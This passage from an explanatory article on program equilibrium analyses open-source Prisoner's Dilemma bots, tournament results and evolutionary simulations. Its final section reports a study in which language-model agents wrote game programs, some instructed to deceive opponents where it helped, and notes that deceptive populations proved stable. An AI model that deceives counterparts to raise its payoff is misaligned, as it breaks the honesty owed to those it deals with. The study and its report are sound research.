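| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| εGFB | D, ε | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot, θ at most 1 − ε | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot, θ above 1 − ε | D, D | C, C | ε, D | ε, D |
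| CooperateBot | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | ε, D | ε, D |
| BudgetBot | D, D | D, D | mostly C, C | ε, D |

The entries assume that all proof limits are large enough and that PrudentBot's second limit is far larger than the limits of the programs it examines. They also assume that a proof search takes longer than the one second BudgetBot allows for its simulation, but that a chain of simulations usually finishes in time.

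CwC, which uses only the copy test, defects against every program whose text differs from its own. A reworded copy of CwC makes the same comparison, so the two defect against each other. The proof-based programs defect because they find no proof that CwC cooperates, and BudgetBot defects because its simulation of CwC returns D. εGFB copies CwC's defection unless its random clause applies. CooperateBot always cooperates, so CwC gets a payoff of 4 against it.

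DUPOC, which uses only the proof test, cooperates with CIMCIC, both PrudentBots and copies of itself by Löb's theorem, and with εGFB by the proof above. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove because its code has only one possible result. No proof of cooperation exists for CwC, DefectBot or BudgetBot, because all three defect. BudgetBot defects because it runs out of time during DUPOC's search.

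With the simulation test alone, two versions of εGFB cooperate with each other because their chain of simulations ends with C. εGFB also cooperates with CooperateBot, since simulating it returns C, and the theorem covers DUPOC, CIMCIC and the tolerant PrudentBot. CwC, DefectBot and the stricter PrudentBot always defect against εGFB, so εGFB can cooperate with them only through its random clause. Against BudgetBot, the chain usually ends in time.

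An exact copy of P passes the copy clause. A reworded copy passes the proof clause or, if that fails, the simulation clause. Against DUPOC, P cooperates if it finds a proof, its random clause applies, or its simulation of DUPOC returns C. DUPOC's cooperation therefore always makes P cooperate, and the argument for DUPOC and εGFB still works when P replaces εGFB. Only DUPOC's proof limit has to be large enough, since P can fall back on simulation. CIMCIC can derive the implication it needs directly from P's code. εGFB copies P's move, and P can detect this by proof or by simulation. The remaining rows are the same as for simulation alone, except that BudgetBot runs out of time during P's proof search.

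### What the copy and proof clauses add

P gets the same result as simulation alone in every row except the last, where it does worse. An opponent that is certain to cooperate with P passes any simulation that finishes, so the copy and proof clauses can help P recognise more certain cooperators only when the simulation doesn't have time to finish.

Either can still save P time by sparing it a long chain of simulations. A proof can also replace a simulation that would miss a deadline. Suppose simulated code runs ten times slower than the original, each program has ten seconds, and the opponent runs a two-second loop before cooperating. Simulating the opponent would take 20 seconds, but a proof by induction that the loop ends can be short.

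The copy clause also makes P easier to reason about, which can lead an opponent to cooperate with P but defect against εGFB. One such opponent cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate with their own copies, whatever random bits they draw. P passes this test because its copy clause makes it cooperate before it uses any random bits. εGFB fails because its chain never ends if the random clause never applies. The probability of that is zero, but the opponent requires a proof that covers every sequence of bits.

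### Cooperating more and earning less

The simulation clause detects cooperation that has no short proof, but this can lower P's payoff. The eight programs in the main library of Duclaux and colleagues are a convenient test. One of them, DBot, defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot and cooperates otherwise. The payoffs below use ε = 0.01 for P.

| Opponent | DUPOC earns | P earns |
|---|---|---|
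| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 0.99 |
| TitForTatBot | 3 | 3 |
| OBot | 1 | 1.01 |
| DBot | 4 | 2.98 |
| EBot | 4 | 2.98 |
| DUPOC | 3 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 4 | 3 |
| *Total* | 23 | 19.96 |

The first column follows from the outcomes Duclaux and colleagues report, and the second from P's code. P earns less against DBot, EBot and CUPOD because it detects that they usually or always cooperate, and then cooperates too. CUPOD, for instance, defects only if it can prove that P defects. No such proof exists, because P's random clause makes it cooperate sometimes. CUPOD therefore cooperates, P's simulation returns C, and both earn 3.

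DUPOC's results against DBot and EBot depend on the unsolved question of how long a proof must be to show that a search fails. If short proofs exist, DUPOC cooperates with both and its total falls to 21, which is still more than P earns.

Simulation helps P when the opponent's cooperation depends on P's. Suppose someone writes εGFB in such tangled code that no short proof about it exists. DUPOC then defects, the tangled program copies the defection 99 percent of the time, and DUPOC earns 1.03. P simulates the program and earns 3. The simulation clause therefore gains P 1.97 points against this opponent, but loses P 1 point against an equally tangled program that always cooperates. It raises P's average payoff if the first kind of program is more than about half as common as the second.

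Both P and DUPOC are in equilibrium with their own copies, so the choice between them depends on which other programs a player expects to meet.

### Partners lost through an extra clause

Suppose P has ε = 0.05 and meets a PrudentBot that cooperates only if it is at least 99 percent certain that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. P defects against DefectBot only 95 percent of the time, so PrudentBot defects. P then earns 0.95 on average, and PrudentBot earns 1.15. The same PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC, and both earn 3. In this match, P would do better without its random and simulation clauses.

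Lowering ε to 0.01 restores cooperation but raises the average length of a chain of simulations from 19 to 99. Two separate random clauses with ε = 0.01 would make P cooperate with DefectBot 1.99 percent of the time, which is again too often. If PrudentBot requires certainty, as the original version does, no positive ε is small enough.

P's proof clause can also lead a PrudentBot to defect against P. To verify how often εGFB defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot only has to check a few random bits. But P first searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot also has to prove that this search fails. It is unknown whether that proof fits within PrudentBot's limit when its two searches share a limit close to P's. Such a PrudentBot could cooperate with εGFB and defect against P, even if εGFB and P use the same ε.

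Adding a stronger proof test can also lose opponents. For example, adding □□Q loses the standard PrudentBot. A slow clause can have the same effect if it runs too early, as with BudgetBot.

### The LessWrong tournaments

People have submitted combined programs to several tournaments. In the 2013 tournament on LessWrong, each of the 21 entries was a Scheme function that received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. Every program played each of the others once. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three programs chose their moves at random and scored 39, 38 and 36 points. The winning program was weighted towards defection.

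Besides EBot, at least two entries combined tests. HonoreDB's program simulated its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot. It defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise simulated the opponent and copied its move. It came second to last with 23 points. The program by selbram also copied its opponent's simulated move, but first checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own source code properly. The check was meant to make it defect against simple programs, but it defected against everyone and scored 34, tying with two others for fourth place.

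*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites the random winners as a sign that analysing programs proved fragile. The evidence from a commenter's 100 reruns is less clear. The original winner fell to third with an average of 34.95, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh. Quinn's entry came first with 37.08, followed by selbram's with 36.15. But careful analysis contributed little to these two results either. According to one commenter, Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBots and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting. Quinn explained that the wait was meant to make opponents that simulated it time out.

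The original scores were also noisy. Three entries that always cooperated received 24, 26 and 28 points, but their averages over the reruns were within 0.1 of each other.

The tournament was a poor test of equilibrium. No program played its own copy, and the rules banned entrants from copying each other's code, so a copy test could almost never pass. Equilibrium also depends on what a player could gain by switching to any possible program, while the tournament compared only the submitted programs. Three of these were CooperateBots, so exploiting CooperateBots was worth more than it might be in another pool.

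A second LessWrong tournament followed in 2014, this time with 100 rounds per match. As *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* recounts, its organiser provided a safe way to simulate the opponent. Eleven programs took part. CheeseBot, one of the two joint winners, ran its tests in order, much as P does:

1. It defected if the opponent had defected in the previous round.
2. It defected if the opponent did not defect against DefectBot.
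3. It cooperated if simulations of later rounds showed that the opponent would punish a defection.
4. It cooperated if the opponent behaved like a program that mirrors its opponent.
5. It cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defected.

The first two tests can each rule out cooperation, and the next two can each lead to it. The organiser ran the whole contest 1,000 times. In 963 runs, CheeseBot and two other programs that tested whether the opponent would punish defection reached the final round and tied.

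These results depend on repetition, which lets a program punish a defection in a later round. The elimination format also rewarded moves that lowered a program's own score if they lowered its opponent's score more. CheeseBot's author noted that TatForTit lost 2 points by defecting near the end of a match but made CheeseBot lose 5.

### The Manifold tournament

The tournament that Filan entered, Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, had a stricter code limit of 240 characters of JavaScript. Each program received the opponent's code, both programs' ID numbers, the match history and a function for running other code. Every program played a match of 1 to 100 games against every program, including itself. Each program got 2 points per game for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got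 0. Each match added a program's average points per game to its score, so a program in a field of 42 cooperators would score 84.

Of the 62 submissions, 42 passed the checks for errors and forbidden code. The winner, by a user called Multicore, was a combined program. It cooperated if the opponent had the same ID as itself. Otherwise, it used simulation to predict the opponent's next move and the opponent's moves after one and two defections. If the predictions were cooperate, defect, defect, it played tit for tat, and if not, it defected. It scored 85.5, and the runner-up, which used a list of fixed responses, scored 80.0.

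The ID check contributed almost nothing to the win. It affected only the winner's match against itself, where it could add at most 1 point.

The winning program was also exploitable. Its simulations tested how the opponent responded to tit for tat's code instead of the winner's own. The winner also cooperated whenever its simulation produced an error. An opponent could deliberately crash when given that tit-for-tat code and defect against everyone else. The winner would then cooperate in every game and earn nothing. Two copies of the winner are therefore not in equilibrium. Nobody could prepare this attack during the tournament because Multicore submitted the code privately.

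Three public entries also combined a self-check with another test. One cooperated if the opponent's text matched its own or did not contain the word "Math", which appears in JavaScript code that generates random numbers. It therefore cooperated with the plain DefectBot. It scored 48.0, while DefectBot scored 57.0. The other two checked for their own ID and otherwise simulated how the opponent treated CooperateBot and DefectBot. Both declared a variable that the tournament's code had already declared, and the organiser disqualified them for syntax errors.

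Some entries cooperated only with particular IDs, which raised the scores of several leading programs. Multicore had four such helpers without arranging for any, but calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without helpers.

### Simulated populations

Duclaux and colleagues studied the same kind of competition without relying on one tournament's entries. They started with random mixtures of their eight programs and let each program's share grow when it earned more than the average. Every mixture they sampled ended in full cooperation. DUPOC sometimes survived alone, but usually survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

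The three surviving programs all cooperate with one another, so they earn the same payoffs, but they differ in which newcomers could invade them. DefectBot, DBot and EBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots, but none of the eight programs earns more than DUPOC in a population of DUPOCs. P cooperates with all three survivors and would earn the same 3 points among them. The simulations didn't include P, so they don't show how it would fare in the earlier stages, when defectors are still common.

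The result also depends somewhat on which programs are in the library. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that single out DUPOC and CUPOD by their texts, 97.5 percent of the starting mixtures reached full cooperation.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can write the programs too. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had pairs of agents based on Kimi-K2 write Python programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. Each agent wrote ten programs and saw the opponent's previous program before writing the next. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

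The programs read their opponents' code much less after the first round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat that relied on the history of play. Much of the code reading thus moved from the program to its author, who could study the opponent's last program before writing a new one. A player who submits only one program cannot do this.

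Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner classified programs by purpose, such as exploiting a weakness or defending against one, but didn't record how many combined several tests. One program in the Coin Game simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result.

The evolutionary analysis compared only the three kinds of instructions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, while in the Coin Game the plain payoff maximisers took over. These results don't show that any pair of programs was in equilibrium, because a program that no agent wrote might have earned more.

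The same study gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and tested whether the models could predict which strategies would cooperate throughout ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden. Models did worse on strategies that used random numbers. A designer might add such a prediction to P as another accepting test. Even if the model predicted how the opponent would treat P itself, any mistaken prediction of cooperation would make P cooperate with an opponent that might defect.

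In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them. The paper predicts that two strategies with similar clauses about conditional cooperation will recognise each other. This recognition works like a looser copy test, so it is sound only if the model interprets similar clauses in the same way.
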